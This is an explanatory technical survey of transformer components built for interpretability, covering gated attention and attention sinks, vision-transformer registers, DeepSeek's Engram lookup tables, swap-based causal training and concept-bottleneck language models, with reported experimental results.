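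Researchers disagree about whether the old sinks disappeared in gpt-oss. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, report that it has neither attention sinks nor massive activations on real tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports first-token sinks in the middle layers of the larger gpt-oss model. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) reports that three of gpt-oss's full-attention layers had measurable sinks, and that these sinks could be strengthened by adjusting an earlier layer.

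Averaging may explain part of the disagreement. The 2026 study that found no sinks averaged attention over all layers, but half the layers in gpt-oss can attend only to the most recent 128 tokens. In a long text, those layers cannot attend to the first token, so the average would understate any sink in the other layers.

A more controlled test suggests that the replacement is partial. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) added the same kind of sink value to a 10-billion-parameter pilot model. The added sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the sink in others. Adding it brought no consistent improvement, and the final design omits it. One possible reason, which *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* suggests for gpt-oss, is that the new sink has no value vector. A real first token can add a small constant vector to the head's output, which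 the number s cannot do.

### A gate after attention

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave heads an explicit gate instead:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the head's output, X is the normalised residual stream at the current token, and W is a learned matrix. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) turns each result into a number between 0 and 1. A head that finds no bracket can now attend anywhere, as long as its gate is close to 0.

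They trained 15-billion-parameter models on 400 billion tokens with different versions of the gate. All but one of the gates in the table act on the head's output.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One number per coordinate of the output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Same numbers for every head | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
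| On the values, before attention combines them | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Learned but independent of the input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| One number per coordinate, limited to 0.5–1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The most informative result is in the last row, where the gate never fell below 0.5 and so could not switch a head off. The sink remained almost intact. The input-independent gate also left most of the sink in place, because a head must be on for some tokens and off for others. The sink nearly disappeared only when each head had its own gate that could close in response to the current token, which is good evidence that the sink had been switching heads off for particular tokens.

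Extra parameters don't explain the gates' lower perplexity. Sixteen more query heads per layer added 201 million parameters, as many as the per-coordinate gate, but lowered perplexity only to 5.953. A gate with one number per head lowered it further and added only 1.6 million parameters.

Sun and colleagues independently repeated the experiment in their 7-billion-parameter model. A per-coordinate gate cut the sink ratio from 46.0% to 4.5% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 202, while input-independent gates left the ratio above 41%. Perplexity fell only from 10.1 to 10.0, so the reduction in sinks looks more reliable than the improvement in prediction.

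In their 2026 study of attention and residual sinks, Qiu and colleagues tested more directly whether the gate replaces massive activations. They capped the values in the residual stream of 2-billion-parameter models during training, which blocks these activations. Without a gate, training diverged when the cap was 100 or lower. With one, a cap of 10 raised the loss only from 1.957 to 1.960, so the gated model could do almost as well without large values.

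The gate did not remove every workaround of this kind. Both gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next, a model with gated attention, still have what the same study calls residual sinks, a few coordinates that are large on nearly every token. These coordinates make the vector longer, so when normalisation divides by its length, all the other coordinates shrink, much as a sink token shrinks a head's output. An attention gate can't do this because it acts in a different place. Adding a second gate after the normalisation step reduced the largest activation in the gated 2-billion-parameter model from about 2,800 to 430 and slightly lowered the loss. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a variant of a small Llama model in which adding a second normalisation step made the problem worse, strengthening the sinks and enlarging the outliers.

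### What else the gate does

Much of the gate's benefit comes from adding a nonlinear step rather than from replacing the sink. An ordinary head has nothing nonlinear between the matrix that forms the values and the matrix that writes the output, so the two act as a single, more limited matrix. Normalising each head's output also adds a nonlinear step, and it achieved about two-thirds of the gate's improvement in perplexity without any gate. The version of the gate limited to 0.5–1 achieved nearly half of the improvement with the sink still in place.

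The gate also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model, a higher learning rate made the ordinary version diverge, while the gated version trained normally and ended with slightly lower perplexity than at the usual rate. Qiu and colleagues also extended the context of a gated and an ordinary model from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens by changing their position encoding, without further training. On a test of long-text abilities at the full length, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7, although they had been nearly equal at 32,000 tokens before the change. They suggest that the ordinary model did worse because sinks adapt poorly to altered position encoding.

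These other functions make the gate's values harder to interpret. The per-coordinate gate averaged 0.116, so most of a head's output is close to zero even in normal operation. A low value doesn't show that the head found nothing relevant, only that the model scaled down that coordinate.

The sink may also do more than switch heads off. Sun and colleagues found that sink heads mostly attend to nearby tokens, and they suggest that the sink helps these heads ignore distant text. When they computed the training loss only on tokens with at least 1,024 tokens before them, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 13.0% without any gate.

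### Registers for images

Darcet and colleagues added registers to vision transformers. These are a few extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image. Each begins as a learned vector and passes through every layer with the patches, and the model discards its output at the end. Four registers add less than 2% to the computation.

They trained models with and without registers. In the models with registers, no patch had an unusually long vector, and all the outliers were registers. The stored information had also moved to the registers. On aircraft photographs, a classifier scored 73.3% using an outlier patch from a model without registers and 71.1% using the single register of another model. Unlike the attention gate, registers give the workaround its own place but otherwise leave it unchanged.

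Adding registers made DINOv2's image patches more useful for finding objects without labels, raising its score on that benchmark from 35.3 to 55.4. Its image classification accuracy rose slightly, from 84.3% to 84.8%. For OpenCLIP, a model trained on images with captions, the object-finding score fell from 38.8 to 37.1, apparently because the outliers had already been filtered out of the features used for that test.

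One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, but classification kept improving with more. Some registers also attended to different objects in a scene, although the training did not require this.

### Redirecting the neurons that already do it

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, showed that a finished model can get most of this benefit without retraining. In one OpenCLIP model, fewer than ten neurons in one layer seemed to produce the outliers. Their method has three steps:

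1. Run the model on many images and find the neurons in the early layers that are most active, on average, at outlier patches.
2. Add one token to the input, with every coordinate set to zero.
3. For each of these neurons, copy its highest activity on any token to the new token, and set its activity to zero everywhere else.

The outliers then appeared only on the new token. Choosing random neurons instead did not move them, even when the researchers gave those neurons equally high activity. On the same object-finding benchmark, the standard DINOv2 scored 32.2, the version with an untrained register 53.8, and a separately trained version with four learned registers 56.2.

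Switching the neurons off without moving the outliers elsewhere lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. The researchers then gave each attention head a fixed key and value, equal to the register's average over 1,000 images, and accuracy returned to 71.3%. These vectors are the same for every image, so they carry no information about the current one. A classifier can read an image's content from the outliers, but OpenCLIP apparently didn't need to get it from them for this task, which complicates the idea that the outliers are a memory. A fuller test would make the same replacement in DINOv2, where the evidence of stored information is strongest.

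A trained model may therefore need only a new place for an existing mechanism, if a few neurons control that mechanism and the rest of the network can already use the result. Training is more likely to matter when the new part is meant to develop abilities that the old mechanism lacked. Jiang and colleagues found some sign of this in DINOv2's four trained registers. When they merged the four into one token, it had a similar but not identical effect on the other tokens, with a cosine similarity of 0.834. They tested mainly two models and left language models for later work.

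### Why this replacement is easier to check

Attention sinks are a favourable case for rebuilding because their function is simple. One number per head can perform most of it, and the designer doesn't need labels or a list of facts. Researchers can also measure the learned workaround on any text, so they can see how much of it remains after adding the new component.

A known-entity gate has neither advantage. Its function depends on what a particular model can recall, and no single measurement shows how much of the original signal remains. Even for sinks, researchers have to check each layer, as the conflicting results for gpt-oss show. They also have to test the new component separately, because a sink can disappear when a gate replaces it or, as in the long-text experiment, when training removes much of the need for it.

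## Giving the model a lookup table for names and set phrases

A component that handles names has to supply information, whereas an attention sink only has to make a head's output small. To answer a question about Diana, Princess of Wales, for example, a model needs information about who she was. Ordinary transformers assemble this information over several early layers. In January 2026, researchers at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced Engram, a component that looks up some of this information in a table. Engram is a form of built-in wiring because its designers supply the lookup mechanism, while training fills in the table.

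### How a model assembles a name

In 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the vector at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" after each early layer and had a language model describe it. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which introduced Engram, reproduces the results as its motivating example.

| Layer | Description of the vector at "Wales" |
|---|---|
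| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title for female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, the first wife of Prince Charles |

The model needs six layers to get from the last word of the name to the person. This is a single name, but a larger study also places the work in early layers. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for "entity cells", single feed-forward neurons that respond to one particular person, place or thing. They gave seven models prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name. If z is a neuron's activity measured against its usual level on other text, its score is

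S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The top-ranked neuron for a name is therefore strongly active regardless of the question about it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top-ranked neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers for 99% of 200 well-known names.

The researchers then multiplied Barack Obama's neuron by −3. The model's recall of facts about him fell to 12% of its original level, while its recall of facts about Donald Trump barely changed. Of the 200 names, 131 showed the same selective loss. The researchers also replaced names in questions with "X", put an average entity vector at that position, and activated the original name's neuron. A correct first token was among the model's top five predictions for 63% of questions, compared with 2% when they activated a different name's neuron.

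Both interventions were artificial. The first reversed a neuron's sign and tripled it, which does more than remove its contribution. For the second, the researchers chose the best strength for each name from values up to 200. They also used only questions that the model could answer with the name in place. The results show that these neurons can control recall, but not how much the model relies on them at their normal values. The effects were weaker in the other model families.

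Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, as did versions of "Paris" in several languages. Yona and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent the entity instead of its spelling. But in their list, "Troy" shares its neuron with "Helen of Troy", and "Madrid" with "Atlético de Madrid", so some of the neurons may respond mainly to the last word.

### How Engram looks up a phrase

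Engram first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, accents or a leading space, so "Apple" and " apple" get the same number. This merging reduces a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%. At each position, Engram then uses the last two merged tokens as one key and the last three as another.

A table with a row for every possible key would be far too large. DeepSeek's current version has 99,092 merged tokens, which could form 9.8 billion pairs. Engram therefore uses hash functions, fixed arithmetic that turns a key into a row number. Each key length has eight tables, each with its own hash function. In the current version each table has about 16 million rows, so about 600 possible pairs share each row, although most pairs never occur in real text. Two phrases that share a row in one table will almost certainly have different rows in the other seven. Engram joins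 the 16 retrieved rows into one vector, e.

The same phrase always retrieves the same rows, whatever the text is about. To adjust for context, Engram computes a gate from e and the residual stream h at the current position:

k = W₁e, v = W₂e

α = σ( norm(h) · norm(k) / √d )

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, d is the width of the stream, and σ is the same function as in gated attention. The function norm rescales a vector to length √d, so the score inside σ is √d times the cosine of the angle between h and k (ignoring some learned scaling). In a model with d = 2,560, a cosine of 0.04 gives a gate of 0.88, and a cosine of −0.04 gives 0.12. Perpendicular vectors give 0.5, so the gate is half open when the retrieved key is unrelated to the context.

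The gated vector is u = αv. A short convolution then mixes in the gated vectors from three, six and nine positions earlier, and Engram adds the result to the stream before the layer's attention step:

y(t) = u(t) + SiLU( c₀⊙norm(u(t)) + c₁⊙norm(u(t − 3)) + c₂⊙norm(u(t − 6)) + c₃⊙norm(u(t − 9)) )

SiLU is a simple nonlinear function, and each c is a learned set of weights, one per coordinate.

Suppose a text begins "Diana, Princess of Wales", with each word and the comma as one token. Engram uses these keys:

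| Current token | Two-token key | Three-token key |
|---|---|---|
| "," | diana , | none |
| "Princess" | , princess | diana , princess |
| "of" | princess of | , princess of |
| "Wales" | of wales | princess of wales |

The three-token key at "Princess" contains Diana's name, so its rows can hold information specific to her. Neither key at "Wales" includes her name, so the rows there are the same for Diana and for Catherine, the present Princess of Wales, and can only hold information that suits both, such as the meaning of the title. The convolution partly makes up for this because it includes the comma three positions earlier, where the two-token key is "diana ,". Attention can also bring over what the model retrieved at "Princess". Engram supplies ready-made parts of the name, but the rest of the network still has to join them.

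The table replaces some of the work of the early layers, but the network must still recognise one person under several names, including misspellings and nicknames. "Dianna" has different tokens from "Diana" and so retrieves different rows, whereas most misspellings of Obama's name activated the same entity cell.

Putting the table in an early layer saves more of the assembly work, but the gate needs some context from attention to measure whether the rows are relevant. Cheng and colleagues tried a single table at each depth of a 12-layer model. Layer 2 was best, with a loss of 1.770 compared with 1.808 for the model without a table. Layer 1, which comes before any attention has happened, was worse, and so were deeper layers. Splitting the same table between layers 2 and 6 lowered the loss slightly further, to 1.768. Removing the gate or the merging of tokens hurt performance considerably,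 while removing the convolution made little difference.

### A comparison at equal size

The baseline for the main experiment was a mixture-of-experts model, in which each feed-forward layer contains many separate networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Most of the model's parameters are therefore inactive at any moment, as are most rows of a lookup table. This lets researchers exchange experts for table rows without changing the amount of computation.

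Cheng and colleagues kept the total size fixed and varied how they split the inactive parameters between experts and the table. The loss followed a U-shaped curve. In models with about 10 billion parameters, it was 1.7248 with experts alone and 1.7109 with about 80% experts and 20% table, a 1.4% reduction in perplexity. With only 40% of the inactive parameters in experts, the model still did about as well as the one without a table. As the experts' share fell further, the loss kept rising, because a table can't do the computation that experts do.

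They then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. The baseline had 72 routed experts per layer. Engram-27B had 55, plus a 5.7-billion-parameter memory split between layers 2 and 15 of 30.

| Test | Subject | Baseline | Engram-27B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 57.4 | 60.4 | +3.0 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 | +1.9 |
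| PopQA | Facts about people and things, many obscure | 19.2 | 19.4 | +0.2 |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 50.9 | 55.9 | +5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 70.1 | 73.8 | +3.7 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 37.8 | 40.8 | +3.0 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | +2.4 |

(The paper's abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but that is the gain on a corrected version of the test, MMLU-Redux.)

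Reasoning improved most and scores on PopQA hardly improved, even though PopQA tests facts about obscure people, where a table of names should help most. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the lookup freeing early layers for other work, which in effect makes the network deeper. To test this, they compared the internal vectors of Engram-27B and the baseline using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two layers treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Engram's layer 5 most resembled roughly layer 12 of the baseline. Predictions read from Engram's early layers were also closer to its final predictions than the baseline's were to its own.

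This fits their explanation, but the layer comparison used only vectors at the last token of names, where the table should make the most difference. The comparison doesn't show that Engram-27B is seven layers ahead on ordinary text, or that the freed layers do more reasoning. Describing the vector at "Wales" layer by layer in both models would test more directly whether the table lets the model assemble a name in fewer layers.

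Part of the benefit may also come simply from Engram giving every position direct information about the previous two tokens, which the baseline had no short convolution or shifted keys to provide. Such links improve reasoning and retrieval from long texts by themselves, as experiments with Canon layers showed. Engram-27B also did much better on long texts. It scored 97.0, against the baseline's 84.2, on a test of finding several facts hidden in a long document, even when the researchers stopped its training early so that both models started with the same loss. A baseline with a short convolution would show how much of these gains comes from the stored vectors.

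### Two large models with tables

DeepSeek put Engram into a large released model in September 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in Engram tables, about 26% of the total. The tables are in the second and fifteenth layers, and they also have keys of four tokens. In "Diana, Princess of Wales", a four-token key at "Wales" would still reach back only to the comma, missing "Diana". DeepSeek left out the convolution because its benefit did not justify the complexity it added to running the model. Without it, only attention can bring Diana's name to "Wales".

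*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a similar component in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The model has 125 billion parameters in its main network and 51 billion in tables, which are all in a single layer near the start. It keeps the convolution but does not merge tokens, so "Apple" and "apple" have different rows. The team found that one layer was enough and that no depth was consistently best.

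The Qwen team also found that larger tables kept lowering the loss while benchmark scores levelled off, and that the split of a fixed number of parameters that gave the lowest loss was not the one that gave the best benchmark scores. The U-shaped curve was based on loss alone, so its best split may not be the best for the model's abilities.

Much of the table's appeal is its efficiency. The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory while the GPU is still working on the first layer. Cheng and colleagues added a 100-billion-parameter table to a small model this way, and the model lost less than 3% of its speed. Experts can't be fetched this early, because which ones are needed depends on the model's internal state as it runs.

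### Switching the table off

To see what the table contributes, Cheng and colleagues set its output to zero in the trained Engram-27B. The model kept 29–44% of its original score on tests of factual knowledge, with the lowest figure, 29%, on TriviaQA. It kept 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text provided.

They caution that the model never ran without its table during training, so some of the loss may come from giving the later layers an unfamiliar input rather than from missing knowledge. They therefore interpret only the two extremes and draw no conclusions about tasks that mix several abilities. The test formats may also exaggerate the contrast. C3, the reading test on which the model kept 93%, is multiple choice, so guessing earns some points, while TriviaQA requires the answer itself.

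The ablation also can't show that the table gave the model knowledge it would otherwise have lacked. The baseline scored 48.8 on TriviaQA without any table, only 1.9 points below Engram-27B. Training seems to have put facts in the table that would otherwise have been in the experts. This helps anyone trying to locate facts in the model, even if it knows few additional ones.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, repeated the test on the two large models by setting every row to zero.

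| Test | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: with tables | Without | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next: with tables | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 52.4 | 15.6 | 39.6 | 26.7 |
| TriviaQA | 82.8 | 68.4 | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| NQ-open (questions from web searches) | 32.7 | 23.4 | 32.9 | 27.8 |

DeepSeek's model kept 83% of its TriviaQA score, compared with 29% for Engram-27B, but only 30% of its PopQA score. Apparently, this larger model can also get much of the better-known information from its main network, while obscure facts depend heavily on the tables. Qwen's model depends less on its table in every test. Such a component therefore takes over more of the job in some models than in others, so ablation results from one model are a poor guide to another.

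### Does the gate show that a model knows a name?

Known-entity features indicate whether the model has learned about a named entity. Engram's rows instead store content that goes with a phrase, so they can help the model produce Diana's date of birth but don't indicate whether it has learned enough to answer.

The lookup can't provide that sign by itself because it returns rows for any phrase. If someone asks about an invented person, the hash functions still return 16 rows, which training has filled with content for other phrases that share them.

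The gate is a more plausible candidate. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, it opens at the end of "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way", much as a name detector would. But it also opens at the end of "By the way", a familiar phrase with no facts to recall. Engram-27B has two table layers and four parallel residual streams, so it computes eight gates for each token. Cheng and colleagues displayed the gates that best matched recognisable phrases and noted that others had no clear pattern.

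Chen and colleagues measured the gates in the large models to compress the tables. In DeepSeek's model, the gate tends to be small for common phrases and larger for rare names. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", one gate is 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". All of these values are below 0.5, so someone monitoring the gate could not use 0.5 as the threshold between unknown and known. Rarity in this study also isn't a good guide to what the model knows, because the researchers counted phrases in a sample of 115 million tokens, while DeepSeek trained the model on 45 trillion. A phrase missing from the sample could still have been common in training.

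The gate also varies with context. For the phrase "a good", the combined strength of the gates was 57 times higher in "key to a good holiday" than in "there is a good and clear reason". This makes sense because training adjusts the gates to predict the next word, and the same stored content can be useful in one sentence but not in another. A signal that the model knows a person should vary much less between sentences.

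In the compression experiments, storing the rows at about one bit per number hardly changed the gates. PopQA accuracy stayed the same when Chen and colleagues used the compressed rows only to compute the gates, but fell by 4 points when they used them only for the content. With fully compressed tables, the model named the wrong author for *The Pianoplayers*. The gate can therefore keep its value when the stored fact is damaged, so an overseer could not use a high gate to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

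No published study seems to have tested whether the gate distinguishes known names from unknown ones. As a first test, researchers could take the labelled names from the known-entity work, record all the gates at each token of a name, and check whether any gate separates the two groups. If one does, they could copy its value from a known name to an unknown one and see whether the model stops declining to answer.

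Ordinary classifiers set a standard for such a test. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers on the residual streams of four models with 11 to 14 billion parameters. These separated real names from invented ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93, while classifiers that used only the spelling reached at most 0.79. The study warns that a model's activations may indicate that someone exists even when the model can't recall anything useful about them, which is a reason to label names by what the model can recall.

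### Redesigned tables

*FactorEngram* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), *Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) and *Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) propose versions of Engram that change what the table stores or how the model finds a row. Each group also trained a model with the original Engram for comparison, which provides some independent evidence about it. The last column below gives the difference in average benchmark score between a model with Engram and one without it. The groups used different tests, so the sizes of the differences aren't directly comparable.

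| Study | Main model | Effect on total size | Change with Engram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 340 million parameters | Table adds 1 billion | +0.96 |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 billion | Table adds 2 billion | +0.20 |
| *Memory Grafting* | 0.92 billion | Same | −0.59 |
| *Memory Grafting* | 2.8 billion | Same | +0.48 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 2 billion | About the same | +0.79 |

These gains are much smaller than those of Engram-27B. *Memory Grafting* suggests that the negative result may come from a table so small that too many phrases share each row. The result for the 1-billion-parameter model is harder to explain away, because perplexity was slightly worse even with two billion extra parameters. All five models are small and had less training than Engram-27B, so the benefit may depend on scale. It may also depend on the kind of data, since *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval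 in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) found that the module did not retrieve by content in an image generator.

*FactorEngram* replaces the single gate. A phrase such as "the bank" may mean a business or the side of a river, and one number can only strengthen or weaken everything stored for it. Yang and colleagues store a set of coefficients z for each phrase and combine them with a dictionary of directions D that all phrases share. Each direction has its own gate:

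α = σ(Dq / √d), e = Dᵀ(z ⊙ α)

Here q is a vector computed from the current context, so the model can use the financial part of "the bank" and suppress the rest. Training also penalises large coefficients, which encourages each phrase to use only a few directions, much as a sparse autoencoder does. An overseer might find this easier to read than Engram's rows if the directions turn out to have recognisable meanings. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the change substantially improved retrieval from long texts, but the average benchmark score was the same as Engram's.

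*Lngram* uses keys computed from the residual stream instead of sequences of text tokens. It applies a learned projection to the stream, divides the result into groups of four coordinates, and turns each group into one of 16 symbols according to which coordinates are positive. Each key is a sequence of two or three of these symbols. Unlike in Engram, two spellings of a name could in principle lead to the same row if the earlier layers represent them similarly. In the 2-billion-parameter comparison, Lngram scored 0.62 points higher than Engram on average. Its disadvantage is that nobody can tell from the text alone which rows a name will use, because that depends on the model's internal state.

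*Memory Grafting* comes closest to copying the original mechanism, because it fills the table with vectors that a trained model has assembled. The researchers chose the million most frequent sequences of each length from two to four tokens. They ran a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on each sequence and stored its internal vector at the last token. The new model looks for the longest sequence in the table that matches the current text, and uses an ordinary Engram table if it finds none. The stored vectors stay fixed, so the new model only has to learn how to use them.

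In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score to 53.86, compared with 52.43 for Engram and 51.95 for the baseline. The number of trainable parameters was the same, but the total size was not, because the fixed vectors take up several times as much storage as the model itself. Vectors from around layer 6 of the larger model helped most, while those from deep layers could make the loss worse. One explanation is that early vectors hold the assembled phrase, while later ones contain the larger model's further processing, which a small model can't use.

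Unlike Engram, this version also has a value m that is 1 if the phrase is in the table and 0 if it isn't. Anyone can read m and check it against the list of phrases. But the list contains the most frequent sequences, so m detects common phrases. It would be 1 for "by the way" and could be 0 for the name of an obscure chemist whose work the model can describe.

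## Training a named part to carry a chosen variable

The value m in *Memory Grafting* shows only whether a phrase is common. To get a value that records whether the model can recall facts about someone, designers can train a part on labels for exactly that. The simplest way is to add a label term to the next-token loss:

L = L(token) + λ·L(label)

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty for disagreeing with the label. This loss doesn't prevent the rest of the model from bypassing the supervised component, so training needs another constraint that makes the rest of the model depend on it.

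### Training on swapped values

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned interchange from a test into a training objective. The designer writes a small program for the task, picks one of its variables, V, and chooses the part of the network, P, that should carry V. Training then uses pairs of inputs, a base b and a source s. The program runs on b with V set to its value for s, and the network runs on b with P set to its value for s. The loss penalises any difference between the two outputs:

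L(swap) = Σ loss( program(b, V from s), network(b, P from s) )

Their smallest example is a network that computes whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. It has two internal units:

u₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

u₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network outputs "yes" if u₁ + u₂ is greater than 1, which is correct for all four possible inputs. But the designer wants u₁ to carry x₁ alone and u₂ to carry x₂ alone. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, copying the first variable from source to base gives the program two 1s, so it outputs "yes". In the network, the same swap gives 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it outputs "no". The network fails 6 of the 32 possible swaps, and a single training update on one of them corrects all six.

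In their main image experiment, each input was a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The researchers left some digits out of some positions in the training images, such as 1, 2 and 3 out of the top right, and then tested the network on the missing combinations. They assigned each quarter of an early layer to the digit in that quarter of the image.

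| Training method | Correct on new combinations | Correct after swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Labels for each quarter | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Extra images, made by exchanging quarters | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Internal swaps within the same position | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Internal swaps across positions | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Internal swaps across positions, plus labels | 96.0% | 96.6% |

Neither labels alone nor swaps within the same position helped. Both left the network without exposure to a 1 in the top right, which all the successful methods provided, including plain extra images. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of filling gaps in the training data than for the value of giving a network the program's structure.

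A language experiment is better evidence on that point. The researchers fine-tuned BERT to determine whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. After training on extra examples, the model answered almost perfectly but did very badly on swaps. Swap training brought both scores close to 100%. Evidently, a model can answer correctly without having the program's variable in the chosen place, and swap training put it there.

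The right location depends on the network. In BERT, the method worked best from layer 6 onward, but in the image network the researchers found later layers ineffective. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) notes that results can vary with the location. It is therefore useful to know where the original circuit computes the variable, even though training will set the new part's contents.

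### Constraining the parts outside the circuit

Swap training never intervenes on parts the designer has not assigned to a variable. Suppose a program computes y = 3x + 2 and stores 3x as its variable. A network could hold 3x in the chosen unit, x in a second unit and 2 − x in a third, and add the three. Every swap of the chosen unit gives the right answer because the other two always sum to 2, but changing either of those two alone changes the output.

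Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, added a loss to prevent this. If Q is any part outside the circuit, the network must still give the correct answer for the base, y(b), when Q takes its value from the source:

L(strict) = Σ loss( y(b), network(b, Q from s) )

They tested this on 16 small transformers, using programs compiled with Tracr as the targets. With the swap loss alone, the models passed every swap test on held-out inputs, but changing parts outside the circuit often changed the output. With both losses, those parts had little effect. The researchers have since released 86 models trained with both losses, for testing circuit-finding tools against known answers.

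The parts outside the circuit could still affect the output. Replacing one with its average value had no effect, but replacing it with zero sometimes did, because the strict loss allows a part to add a constant to the output and zeroing the part removes that constant. The loss also applies only to the kinds of input used in training, so these parts could interfere on other kinds.

Each of these models performs a single task, so its remaining parts serve no other purpose. In a language model, the same parts handle grammar, facts and much else, so a designer cannot require that swapping them leave every output unchanged. The loss would have to cover only the chosen behaviour, such as whether the model declines to answer.

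### Concept neurons beside an unlabelled layer

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, applied labels to the last step before a model's output. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with two layers side by side: a small one with a neuron for each labelled concept, such as "sport" or "business", and an unlabelled one for everything else the model needs to write a sentence. Both feed directly into the layer that scores the next token. To keep the model from relying on the unlabelled layer for the concept as well, they combined five terms:

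L = L(concept) + L(token) + L(detect) + L(hide) + λR

L(concept) trains the labelled neurons to match the concept. L(detect) trains a small classifier to recover the concept from the unlabelled layer. L(hide) trains that layer to keep the classifier from recovering the concept, by minimising Σ p·log p over the classifier's probabilities p. This sum is lowest when the classifier assigns every concept the same probability. R penalises large weights between the concept neurons and the vocabulary, so that each neuron affects fewer tokens. The researchers discard the classifier after training.

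They compared models trained with and without the detecting and hiding terms. To measure control, they set one concept neuron to 100 and the others to 0, let the model write without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check the topic or sentiment of the text.

| Dataset | Concepts | Label accuracy: with hiding | Without | Control: with hiding | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 96.4% | 96.8% | 82% | 57% |
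| Yelp (business reviews) | 2 | 98.6% | 98.3% | 95% | 69% |
| AGnews (news) | 4 | 94.4% | 94.2% | 85% | 52% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia) | 14 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 76% | 21% |

The neurons matched their labels equally well in both versions, so label accuracy did not reveal that they had little effect on one model's output. The control scores were measured with neurons fixed at 100 or 0, which is a strong intervention, so they don't show how much the neurons matter at ordinary values. The constraint may also reduce fluency. On Yelp, the generated text had a perplexity of 13.0, compared with 6.6 for a fine-tuned model without concept neurons, although Sun and colleagues consider differences of this size unimportant.

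The same researchers trained a chatbot with four labelled neurons. Two detect whether a request is benign or harmful, and two control whether the reply is benign or toxic. The detectors were right 99.96% of the time, and setting the control neurons produced the intended kind of reply 91% of the time. Here a user sets the control neurons, whereas a known-entity gate would have to act on its detector automatically.

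*Concept Layers* (2025) criticises this design for being specific to one task and for placing the concepts only at the last layer. Using the last layer is especially problematic for names, because by then the model has already retrieved or invented the facts it will use.

### Thirty-three thousand concepts in Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs trained a whole model around labelled concepts. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens and can fill in several at once. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the model rewrites its final vector before scoring tokens:

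h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Each k is a number between 0 and 1 for one of more than 33,000 labelled concepts, and K is the vector that the concept contributes. The u and U terms do the same for a much larger set of unlabelled concepts, and ε is whatever remains. Since the output layer is linear, every token's score splits exactly into these three contributions. The training loss is

L = L(token) + λ₁L(concept) + λ₂L(rest) + λ₃L(independence)

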